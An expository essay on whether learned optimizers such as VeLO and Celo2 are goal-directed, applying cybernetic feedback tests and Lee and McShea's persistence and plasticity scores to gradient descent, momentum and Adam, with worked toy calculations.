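# Testing whether learned update rules are goal-directed

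## Update rules, learned optimizers and the question of whether one aims at low loss

An update rule, or optimizer, is the procedure that changes a neural network's parameters during training. People wrote the rules in everyday use, of which Adam is the best known. Since 2016 researchers have also been building learned optimizers, which are small neural networks trained to train other networks. A learned optimizer has its particular form because that form reduced a number called the loss. Whether the optimizer is itself trying to reach low loss is a separate question, though it is natural to describe it that way. Cyberneticians and philosophers have proposed tests for goal-directed behaviour since the 1940s, mostly with homing torpedoes, thermostats and animals in mind. The same tests apply to an update rule once its inputs and outputs are clear.

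### Loss, gradient and three hand-written rules

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on its task. For a language model, it measures roughly how improbable the model made the actual next word. Training changes the parameters to try to lower the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, found using calculus. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. A training program normally computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the update rule receives a noisy estimate.

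The simplest rule, gradient descent, steps against the slope. Write x for one parameter, g for its gradient, k for the step number and α for the learning rate, a small number that the experimenter chooses:

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·g(k)

Gradient descent stores nothing between steps. Momentum stores one number per parameter, the velocity h:

h(k+1) = β·h(k) + g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·h(k+1)

With β at a typical 0.9, the velocity is a fading sum of past gradients. Slopes that keep the same sign add up and slopes that flip back and forth cancel, so the parameter picks up speed along a steady descent. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, stores two numbers per parameter:

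m(k+1) = β₁·m(k) + (1 − β₁)·g(k)

v(k+1) = β₂·v(k) + (1 − β₂)·g(k)²

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. The first stored number is a running average of the gradient and the second a running average of its square; *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes them as estimates of the gradient's mean and its uncentred variance. Both start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps. To correct for this, Adam divides m(k+1) by 1 − β₁^(k+1) to get m̂, and v(k+1) by 1 − β₂^(k+1) to get v̂, counting k from 0. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by the square root of v̂, the length of a step depends much more on how consistent the gradient has been than on how steep the loss is. For example, multiplying the loss by a thousand leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged.

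A toy example, worked by hand and not taken from a study, shows how the three rules differ. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)², x starts at 0, and α is 0.1 for all three rules. Gradient descent moves x to 0.60, 1.08, 1.46 and 1.77, covering a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Momentum moves x to 0.60, 1.62, 2.81 and 3.93, overshooting the minimum on the fourth step and raising the loss from about 0.03 to 0.86. Adam moves x to 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, because the gradient keeps its sign and the ratio of the two averages stays close to 1. All three rules received only the gradient as input, not the loss itself.

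### One form for written and learned rules

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, put all such rules into one form:

h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

Here h is the state the rule stores from step to step. F determines how a new gradient changes the state, and the readout weights w turn the state into a change of the parameter. For gradient descent, F returns the gradient and w is −α. Momentum fits this form without changes, again with w = −α. For Adam, the state has to hold m, v, the step count and the corrected ratio, and w selects the ratio and multiplies it by −α.

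A hand-designed rule fixes F in advance. In a learned rule, F is a neural network, and a separate round of training sets its parameters, usually written φ. These parameters change only while researchers are making the rule, whereas the state h changes at every step of every training run, as Adam's averages do.

### How meta-training makes a rule

Researchers call the outer training meta-training, and it repeats a short cycle.

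1. The inner run: the program picks a task, for instance a small image classifier with random starting parameters, and the current version of the rule trains it for some number of steps.
2. The meta-objective: the program scores that run. The usual score is the average loss over the whole run.
3. The outer update: a second optimizer changes φ so as to improve the score. It can do this by differentiating the score back through every step of the inner run, but over long runs those derivatives become very noisy. Many recent projects use evolution strategies instead: they nudge φ at random, compare the scores, and shift φ towards the nudges that scored better.
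4. Freezing: after many cycles the researchers fix φ. From then on the rule trains models it has never met, and its own numbers no longer respond to how well it does.

Another toy calculation shows the cycle at work in the smallest possible learned rule, which is gradient descent with the step size α as the only learned number. The inner run is a single step from x = 0 on the loss (x − 3)². It lands at 6α, and the meta-objective is the loss there, (6α − 3)². The outer updates use plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Starting from 0.1, α moves to 0.388, then 0.469, and settles at 0.5. That value is ideal for this loss because it takes x to the minimum in one step from any starting point. If α is then frozen and the rule is applied to a steeper loss, 4(x − 3)², each step moves x to the other side of the minimum, three times as far away as before, and the loss grows ninefold.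 Every outer update adjusted α to lower the loss, but the result is just a number that multiplies gradients.

### From 2016 to the present rules

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern for later work. Its update rule was an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, with two layers of 20 units. One copy ran on each parameter, all copies shared the same φ, and the gradient was the only outside input. Adam updated φ to reduce the sum of the losses along the run. The paper used the sum for convenience, since scoring only the last loss would have left the earlier steps without a training signal. On a small digit classifier, the learned rule beat tuned Adam and other standard rules. After meta-training on runs of 100 steps, it still beat them at 200 steps and on a network with twice as many hidden units.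 When the classifier used a different common activation function (the simple nonlinear formula inside each unit), the rule lost its advantage and failed to train the network well.

The next landmark, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), used about four thousand TPU-months (months of work on single Google AI chips) for meta-training on a wide mixture of tasks. Meta-training scored each inner run only by its final training loss. On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks similar to those in its meta-training, VeLO without any tuning trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times faster. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO failed to generalize to models above roughly 600 million parameters.

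Progress since then has come from recipes that need less compute. *Celo* (2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, and Celo2, from some of the same researchers, cut it to 4.5. Celo2 is a tiny network with two hidden layers of eight units. After meta-training on classifiers of 8×8-pixel images, it trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a task a million times larger, and beat well-tuned AdamW (a variant of Adam that also shrinks each parameter slightly at every step). Part of the gain came from learning only the shape of the update and leaving a person to tune the learning rate and its schedule. Celo2's best version effectively tied with Muon, a newer hand-written rule that treats a weight matrix as a whole, reaching a validation loss of 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564 on a 124-million-parameter model.

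The strongest results so far come from a new way of meta-training the same network. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) observed that inner runs always begin from random parameters, so most of the compute goes to the easy early steps. They saved states from late in earlier runs and often started new runs from those. This made meta-training unstable, so they steadied it by having the learned rule copy an expert, a hand-written optimizer. At first the score measures only how far the rule's update differs from the expert's in direction and length. The weight then shifts gradually to the task loss until the score depends on nothing else. With Muon as the expert, the retrained Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon stayed ahead at 1.3 billion.

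*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes a network of 37,389 parameters that stores averages of the gradient over separate stretches of the past and sets how much each contributes to the next step. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and scored the network by the change in held-out loss, the loss on data that the inner run had not trained on. Test accuracy averaged 76.5 per cent over nine graph-network tasks, against 73.8 per cent for Adam. This is weaker evidence than the Celo2 comparisons because Adam ran at its default settings.

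In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers have also learned the objective. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* meta-learned both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), is a stronger version of the idea. Its network outputs targets for the agent's policy and internal predictions, and the agent's parameters are then updated to move towards those targets. One set of reading notes, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score on the Atari games as 13.86 (an average over the middle half of the results), above earlier hand-written rules. Because meta-training selected DiscoRL for reward, and the rule itself supplies the loss that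 the agent lowers, the hypothesis to test would be that it aims at high reward rather than low loss.

### What each rule receives

Learned update rules differ widely in their inputs, which limits which tests can be informative. For example, adding a constant to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged, so a rule that receives only gradients cannot respond to the change.

| Rule | Gradient | Parameter values | Loss value | Time |
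|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | current only | no | no | no |
| Momentum | with history | no | no | no |
| Adam | with history | no | no | step count, for the start-up correction |
| LSTM rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues | with history | no | no | no |
| VeLO | with history | yes | yes | steps taken and fraction of the run left |
| Celo2, in both versions | with history | yes | no | no |
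| Rule of Choi and colleagues | with history | yes | no | age of each stored average |

VeLO is the exception. It keeps running averages of the loss over ten timescales, along with their lowest values so far, and turns them into signals that are near −1 when the loss is falling and near 1 when it is rising sharply. It also requires the length of the run in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat. Some cases fall in between. The learned optimizers in *GradMetaNet* (2025) receive the number of steps taken so far but not the number remaining. Celo2's pseudocode lists the loss as an argument of the bookkeeping function, but the published implementation takes only gradients, parameters and the rule's own state.

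Adam and Celo2 get some information about time indirectly, because the experimenter usually sets a schedule that shrinks the learning rate towards the end of the run. That schedule is outside the update rule, whereas VeLO's equivalent emerged inside the rule during meta-training.

### The question, and why Adam is the control

Meta-training has a target, the meta-objective, but that objective is in the researchers' program and is not part of the frozen rule. Selection for low loss may have produced a rule whose behaviour is organised around low loss, so that it would get there another way if the usual one were blocked. Or it may have produced a set of fixed responses to gradient patterns that happened to lower the loss on the meta-training tasks. The toy rule with α = 0.5 is plainly of the second kind, because all it does is multiply the gradient by a fixed number. Its blow-up on the steeper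 loss doesn't settle the question, since a goal-directed rule could also fail under conditions it wasn't trained on.

VeLO is the best candidate for the first kind. Metz and colleagues report that the loss may plateau, or in extreme cases rise, during part of a run. When they varied the length of training, the loss always fell steeply just before the end. By itself, this pattern fits either giving up early progress for a better final result or following a built-in schedule that sets step sizes by the fraction of training left, like those engineers write by hand.

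"Low loss" can also mean several different goals. VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final training loss, and Celo2 to minimize its average over the run. Choi and colleagues used the change in held-out loss as their meta-objective, while Huang and colleagues began by rewarding similarity to another optimizer. A rule that lets the loss rise halfway through a run does badly on the average but may do very well on the final value, so anyone testing for goal-directedness has to specify which goal they mean.

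Adam is the control because it has a short formula that anyone can inspect, it wasn't produced by meta-training, and hardly anyone would say that it wants anything. It also does the same job as a learned optimizer. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for training language models, although its evidence favours Muon for the largest pretraining runs. If a learned rule passes some test of goal-directedness and Adam fails it, the test has detected something that meta-training added. If both pass, either Adam aims at low loss too, or the test detects something weaker, such as following the gradient downhill.

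Adam is not a perfectly clean control. People kept it because it lowers loss, so it too was selected, though by engineers. Adam is also part of the learned systems. Celo2 uses it for embeddings and other one-dimensional parameters, and Choi and colleagues used it for the input and output layers in their main language-model runs. A test on one of those runs therefore tests a mixture of Adam and the learned rule.

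The tests are mostly behavioural, meaning they look only at inputs and outputs. For an update rule, the inputs are the stream of gradients (plus, for VeLO, the loss and the time left) and the outputs are the changes to the parameters. An experimenter can perturb the parameters, change the starting point or alter the inputs, and then check whether the outputs change as a goal of low loss would require. Because a rule's state depends on its past, the same gradient can produce different steps, so the record has to cover whole runs. This approach holds a four-line formula and a neural network to the same standard, so the presence of a network doesn't count as evidence of a goal. A network's internal workings are a separate source of evidence, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found familiar mechanisms such as momentum inside the rules they examined.

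Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two update rules that take the same steps on every input. In the imitation phase that Huang and colleagues used, the best expert for their simpler, element-by-element network to copy was AdamW. If the network had copied AdamW perfectly and meta-training had stopped there, any behavioural test would have had the same result for the network as for the AdamW formula.

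## Steering by error, the feedback test of 1943

The oldest of these behavioural tests comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed classifying the behaviour of anything, machine or animal, by its inputs and outputs alone. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful but credits it with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Update rules look like an easy case for this idea, because on the simplest losses the gradient is proportional to that gap.

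### Active, purposeful, feedback, predictive

The classification first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it.

This criterion does not apply well to a computation. When a parameter goes from 0.60 to 1.08, no energy passes between the rule and the parameter. On the chip, electricity powers the update and the gradient only determines what the update will be. If that electricity counts, every update rule is active, but so is every other program on the chip. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a look back at how cybernetics began, energy is immaterial and information goes round the circuit. The requirement also did not last. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*,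 notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for behaviour that is purposeful but passive in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their 1950 reply to a critic.

Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition. A roulette wheel doesn't, because people design it to be purposeless. Neither does a clock, which is useful and orderly but whose movement has no final condition. Among update rules, the counterpart of the roulette wheel would be a rule that adds a random number to each parameter, and the counterpart of the clock would be a rule that adds 0.1 at every step, whatever the loss. Gradient descent,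 momentum, Adam and the learned rules differ from both, because a change in the loss changes where they take the parameters. To apply the definition to them, the other object would have to be the minimum of the loss, and parameter space would have to stand in for physical space.

The paper further divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. Positive feedback adds to the input, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output with the same sign. In negative feedback, the kind that matters here, the remaining distance to the goal controls the behaviour and holds back outputs that would overshoot. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to modify it. Nahas observes that this example is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.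 He takes the difference to be between a signal that only starts the behaviour and one that keeps adjusting it.

An update rule that took one gradient and then made ten steps from it would get no feedback along the way, like the striking snake in the 1943 paper. Momentum does this to a small extent. If the parameter reaches a flat stretch where the gradient is zero, it coasts for another nine times the length of its last step (with β at 0.9). Apart from this coasting, all the rules here use a fresh gradient at every step. In the hand-written rules, the minus sign in the formula shows that the gradient works against the error. The general form of a learned rule, x + w·h, doesn't guarantee this, and a badly trained network could step uphill, so an experimenter has to run the rule to find out.

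The last division, between predictive and non-predictive feedback, needs some arithmetic first.

### The error on a quadratic

Take the loss f = ½·c·(x − x*)², where x* is the minimum and c is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends upwards. Its gradient is c·(x − x*). Write e for the error, x − x*. Gradient descent with learning rate α subtracts α·c·e from x, and so from e as well:

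e(k+1) = (1 − α·c)·e(k)

So the rule receives a signal proportional to its error although nobody has supplied it with x*. What happens next depends only on the product α·c. These are hand calculations, starting from an error of 1:

| α·c | Error at successive steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | halves every time |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | overshoots, but by less each time |
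| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | swings ever wider |

The error shrinks to zero only if α·c is between 0 and 2. The one-number learned rule from the previous section has α = 0.5, and the curvature in meta-training was 2, which is the row where α·c equals 1. On the steeper loss where the rule diverged, α·c was 4.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described the behavior in the bottom row. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots badly will receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and miss. They compared it with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. The patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They wrote that feedback without enough damping turns positive at certain frequencies. Gradient descent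 at 2.5 has the same defect because every correction is in the right direction but too large.

Is the rule in the bottom row still aiming at the minimum? Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that theories of this family require only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it asymptotically, so the endless oscillation at αc = 2 qualifies. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, treats undamped feedback as a case of a goal-directed machine that keeps missing its goal. Update rules add a difficulty, because the curvature c is a property of the loss. With α fixed at 0.1, the same rule produces the first row on a loss of curvature 5 and the last row on a loss of curvature 25. The feedback test can therefore classify a rule only together with a loss, or a range of losses. A real network has many curvatures at once. If one direction has curvature 1 and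 another has 100, α has to stay below 0.02, and then the error in the shallow direction shrinks by less than 2 per cent a step.

Momentum has a wider range. On the quadratic its error follows

e(k+1) = (1 + β − α·c)·e(k) − β·e(k−1)

and dies away whenever α·c is between 0 and 2(1 + β), which is 3.8 for β = 0.9. At 2.5, where gradient descent blows up, momentum goes 1, −1.5, 0, 1.35, −0.81, and the swings shrink by about 5 per cent a step on average. The price is that momentum also overshoots on gentle losses that gradient descent descends smoothly.

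Adam's steps hardly change when the loss is rescaled, so it behaves much the same whatever c is. With α = 0.1, curvature 25 and a starting error of 1, Adam moves by about 0.1 at first, comes within 0.005 of the minimum on the eleventh step, overshoots to about −0.27 and then turns back. But its first step would be 0.1 even if the minimum were a thousand units away, so the size of the error hardly controls the size of the response. The 1943 definition refers to control by the margin of error, but I can't see a reason to apply it more strictly to Adam than to a household thermostat, the standard example of negative feedback, which switches the heating fully on whether the room is two degrees too cold or ten.

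The experimenter tests a learned rule the same way, but has no formula to consult. They run the rule on quadratics with many different curvatures c and record the errors. The rule's score is the range of c over which the errors shrink. For the learned rule with α = 0.5, that range is everything below 4, as it is for a hand-written rule with the same α.

### Prediction, and what look-ahead looks ahead to

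An amoeba follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. In their account, a bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict, because scent carries information about distance but not time.

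Gradient descent is plainly an amoeba. A better candidate for prediction is Nesterov's accelerated method, a variant of momentum that first carries the parameter along its current course and then takes the gradient at the point where it would land:

y = x(k) + β·(x(k) − x(k−1))

x(k+1) = y − α·g(y)

On the loss (x − 3)² from the previous section, starting at 0 with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, Nesterov's method moves x to 0.60, 1.51, 2.47 and 3.26 in its first four steps, while momentum reaches 3.93 on the fourth. Nesterov's method overshoots the minimum by at most 1.00, compared with 2.13 for momentum.

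So look-ahead helps, but it extrapolates the parameter's own movement, and the minimum is stationary, so there is nothing about it to predict. The cat's kind of prediction can be tested by letting the minimum drift by one unit per step, as it might if the training data were changing. With the same settings, gradient descent ends up trailing the minimum by 5 units, momentum by 0.5 and Nesterov's method by 1.4. Looking ahead makes the tracking worse than plain momentum because the gradient at the look-ahead point pulls the parameter back towards where the minimum is now. In the terms of 1943, Nesterov's method extrapolates the path of the stone but not of the target, and the classification has no category for that combination.

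Control engineering has a more useful vocabulary for this. A PID controller, the commonest kind in industry, adds up three responses to an error: one proportional to the present error, one to its accumulated past (the integral), and one to how fast it is changing (the derivative). Treat the gradient as the error and the update as the controller's output. Gradient descent is then purely proportional. Momentum's velocity is the present gradient plus a fading sum of earlier ones, so it is proportional plus a leaky integral. Nesterov's method, rewritten in terms of the points where it takes the gradient, has the velocity

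u(k+1) = β·u(k) + g(k) + β·(g(k) − g(k−1))

The last term is a derivative response. If the gradient is shrinking quickly, the term is negative and slows the parameter before it reaches its target. Engineers add derivative terms to damp oscillations, and this damping produces the smaller overshoot above. The response can be called prediction, but the formula uses only the last two gradients and a stored velocity.

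VeLO's steep drop in loss near the end of a run is tied to a deadline, not to any movement of the minimum, although it may look more like foresight.

### Optimizers as controllers

Control theorists have modeled optimizers as literal feedback systems. *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (2019) treats many gradient-based optimizers as Lur'e systems, in which a linear system is connected in a loop with one nonlinear element, here the gradient. Gradient descent, momentum and Nesterov's method all fit. Adam does not fit directly, because it divides one stored average by the square root of another, which is not a linear operation.

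Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, used the loop to derive guarantees. Their method describes the gradient only by inequalities that its inputs and outputs must satisfy, for instance that the slope rises no faster than some limit. A computer can then solve a small optimization problem to check whether the loop settles for every gradient that obeys the inequalities, and how fast. They obtained upper bounds on convergence rates for gradient descent, momentum (which they call the heavy-ball method) and Nesterov's method.

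This extra work is needed because the quadratic test can mislead. Lessard and colleagues give a loss in one variable with a single minimum at 0. Its slope is 25x for x below 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2, so its curvature is always either 1 or 25. Momentum with α = 1/9 and β = 4/9 converges on every quadratic with a curvature between 1 and 25, and those are the best settings for that range. On this loss, however, it can cycle forever through 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80. A learned rule that passed on every quadratic could fail in the same way.

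### Zero gradient and low loss

On the quadratic, the gradient is zero exactly when the parameter is at x*, which is also where the loss is lowest. On other losses these three conditions are not always equivalent, and the feedback signal follows the gradient.

The loss (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 1 has two valleys, one at x = −1.04 where the loss is 0.69 and one at x = 0.96 where it is 1.29, with a hump near 0.08 between them. Gradient descent with α = 0.01, started at 2, converges to 0.96. Its steps shrink as the gradient shrinks, just as on the quadratic, and nothing in its behaviour shows that this is the worse valley. If the feedback test identifies a goal here, it is the bottom of whichever valley the run began in.

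Saddle points count against the view that gradient descent's goal is a zero gradient. The loss x² + (y² − 1)² has zero gradient at x = 0, y = 0, where the loss is 1, and it falls to 0 on either side, at y = 1 and y = −1. A run that starts with y exactly 0 goes to the saddle and stops. But near the saddle the curvature in the y direction is −4, so with α = 0.05 the factor 1 − α·c is 1.2, and any departure of y from zero grows by about a fifth at each step. Starting from y = 0.001, the parameter is about halfway to 1 after 35 steps, and it then goes on to the minimum. This is positive feedback in the 1943 sense, since each step adds to the departure, and it takes the loss from 1 to 0. So "heads for zero gradient" is the wrong description of this run, while "heads downhill from where it is" fits both this case and the two valleys. That is a weaker description than "aims at low loss", which would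 imply that the run ends in the better valley.

VeLO also receives the loss, so it could in principle respond differently in two valleys with identical slopes. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

### Taylor's compass needle

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 classification in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, a motionless object behaves when others move around it. By the same reasoning, a frozen parameter behaves whenever its neighbours change, which is odd but harmless. His complaint about "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 paper never defines the word, and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so a parameter that stops three units from the minimum is correlated with it. On a quadratic,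 one can repair the definition by requiring the error to be zero, but this is impossible to apply when nobody knows where the minimum is, as with any large language model. Taylor also doubted that anyone can identify the goal of a lifeless process without bringing in human purposes, and people do call low loss the goal of training because they want low loss.

Taylor's best-known example was a compass needle, which swings back to north whenever something deflects it. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle as passive but conceded that its return should count as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. Gradient descent then counts as purposeful too, with little further argument, because it moves a parameter until the slope is zero, much as the needle turns until the magnetic torque is zero.

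Ernst von Glasersfeld thought the concession was a mistake. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* he objected that the outside field alone fixes the needle's resting place, whereas a feedback mechanism compares the signal it receives with a reference value of its own, like the setting on a thermostat. A sharper test of an update rule is therefore whether it has a reference value, and for what quantity. Gradient descent could be written as x − α·(g − r), with r equal to zero. A different r would make it settle where the slope equals r. So it has a reference value, but that value is a constant in the formula and applies to the slope. The same is true of momentum, and Adam has no reference value for the loss either. VeLO comes closer because it stores lows of the loss, but those show how well the run has already done and don't set a level for it to reach.

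The 1950 reply also contained a more persuasive example, which *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes at its opening. A car is following a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. It probably wouldn't make much difference. But the example depends on the man being visible, so that an observer can compare the car's path with his. When the target is an unknown minimum, the observer can see only the path of the updates.

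### Scheffler's cat

Israel Scheffler raised the corresponding problem for goals that never turn up, and Tugby sets it out in detail. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse comes. If goal-directed behaviour has to succeed, at least in past trials, the cat may have no goal. If it doesn't have to succeed, the cat's posture fits too many goals, since the cat would also go after a bird or a bowl of cream.

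Training sometimes has no target state to reach. Consider the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), which is roughly the situation of a classifier that already gets every training example right and can only become more confident. The loss falls towards zero as x grows but never reaches it, so there is no minimum x* and the error x − x* is undefined. Gradient descent with α = 1, started at 0, moves x to 0.50, 0.88 and 1.17, and after a thousand steps x is about 6.9 and the loss about 0.001. The gradient is never zero, yet the run is as orderly as any on the quadratic. The 1943 definition has trouble with this run because it includes a final condition. The description "it keeps lowering the loss" still fits, which suggests that the goal of an update rule, if there is one, is better stated as a direction of change than as an end state.

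The problem of too many goals is milder for an update rule than for the cat, which would take the mouse or the cream. Gradient descent would have gone down any other loss just as readily, but one description covers every case, namely that it goes down whatever function supplies the gradients. It carries on when training loss keeps falling while loss on fresh data rises, so lowering the loss on fresh data was never its goal. The learned rule of Choi and colleagues is more interesting because its meta-objective was held-out loss. A task where training loss and held-out loss diverge would show which of them, if either, the rule's behaviour follows.

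Tugby shows how hard it is to define a goal that a system never reaches by what would have happened. On this approach, a cat was after a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared. But suppose the owner offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat loses interest in the mouse, although it had been hunting it. Adding "provided nothing interferes" makes the claim empty if interference means anything that stops the cat from succeeding, because the claim would then be true whatever the cat was after.

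Update rules have an advantage over cats here. For gradient descent on a quadratic, the proviso is that α·c lies between 0 and 2, which can be stated without reference to success or goals and checked before the run starts. The bounds of Lessard and colleagues provide such conditions for much wider families of losses. The family must be stated carefully because, as the cycling momentum example shows, an intact rule can fail solely because of the shape of the loss. A learned rule with a neural network for F has no such ready-made condition. An experimenter can run it on many losses to find where it works, but the results cover only the losses tried.

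## Persistence and plasticity, measured

An experimenter who runs a rule on many losses needs a way to score the resulting trajectories. Two criteria that philosophers developed after 1943, persistence and plasticity, apply directly to trajectories. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces them to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who built on a 1950 book by the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. Sommerhoff wanted one account of goal-directedness that would fit people, organisms without intentions, and machines.

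Nagel called the criteria plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances. Tugby adds that something counts as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome without that compensation. Nagel's standard example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. For an update rule, plasticity would mean reaching low loss from many different initial parameters, and persistence would mean getting back on course after a disturbance to the parameters.

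### Lee and McShea's two scores

Nagel's criteria give yes-or-no answers. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) turned them into numbers. They did this for plasticity because even a random walk on a line or plane without barriers eventually reaches any given point, so a test of whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points would also pass systems that wander aimlessly.

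Their persistence score compares a system with a random mover:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number of good moves (those that bring the system closer to the goal), and R is the share of moves that would be good if the system moved at random from the same position. R is 0.5 on an open line, but on a grid it depends on position. In the paper's example, R is 0.25 where one of the four available moves is good and 1 in a corner where every available move is good. P is undefined in that corner because random moves are always good there. Elsewhere, P is 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance.

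The plasticity score compares a system with a perfectly direct one:

Q = 1/S

To find S, the experimenter groups trajectories by starting distance, takes the median path length in each group, and fits a straight line to those medians against starting distance. S is the slope. A system that always heads straight for the goal travels exactly its starting distance, so S and Q are both 1.

A high score on one measure can accompany a low score on the other. Lee and McShea imagine someone who zigzags, so that nearly every step gets slightly closer to the goal but the whole path is very long. That person has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone else who drifts aimlessly most of the time but occasionally makes a long, straight dash for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

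Lee and McShea measure P without disturbing the system. They reason that a disturbance just leaves the system at a new location, so they measure its tendency to move towards the goal from wherever it is. This is reasonable for a rule with no memory, like gradient descent, but less so for momentum or Adam.

### A bacterium and a human finger

Lee and McShea's first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel with an attractive chemical more concentrated at one end. The bacteria alternate straight runs with tumbles into a random new direction, and the runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea took each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move as good if it led up the gradient. They divided the channel into eleven bands and scored each one separately, with R = 0.5.

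In most bands P was about 0.04. In one middle band, for example, 13,309 of 25,583 moves (52.0 per cent) were good. The band at the strong end of the gradient scored −0.008, which Lee and McShea treated as zero, and the one at the weak end scored 0.157. They attributed both values to how their filtering lost trajectories near the edges.

The plasticity measurement used only bacteria that reached a finish line drawn across the channel. With the line in one place, the slope was 1.401, which makes Q 0.714. With the line closer to the source, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502. Leaving out bacteria that did not arrive in time biases the sample toward short paths.

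In the second demonstration, one person searched for a hidden heat source in 40 runs by touching a metal plate with a single finger, moving one step at a time on a 17 by 9 grid of points. The person could feel the heat from an average of 3.9 steps away, and P was between 0.39 and 0.48 in the bands closest to the source. From four to twelve steps away, P was between 0.09 and 0.26, partly because the person deliberately searched unexplored parts of the plate. The slope of path length against distance was 5.673, giving a Q of 0.176. The person was more persistent than the bacterium and much less plastic.

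### Scoring gradient descent

The same arithmetic works for a toy problem, gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, where each step multiplies the error by 1 − α·c. Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the minimum by r = |1 − α·c|.

If r is below 1, every move is good, so G/N is 1 and P = (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. If r is above 1, no move is good, so G/N is 0 and P = (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. P switches from 1 to −1 at α·c = 2.

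For plasticity, let D be the starting distance. The first step has length α·c·D, and each later step is r times the length of the previous one, so the total path length is D·α·c/(1 − r). When α·c is at most 1, r equals 1 − α·c, so the path has length D and Q is 1. When α·c is between 1 and 2, r equals α·c − 1, so S is α·c/(2 − α·c) and Q is its reciprocal.

| α·c | P | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
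| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | −1 | never arrives | none |

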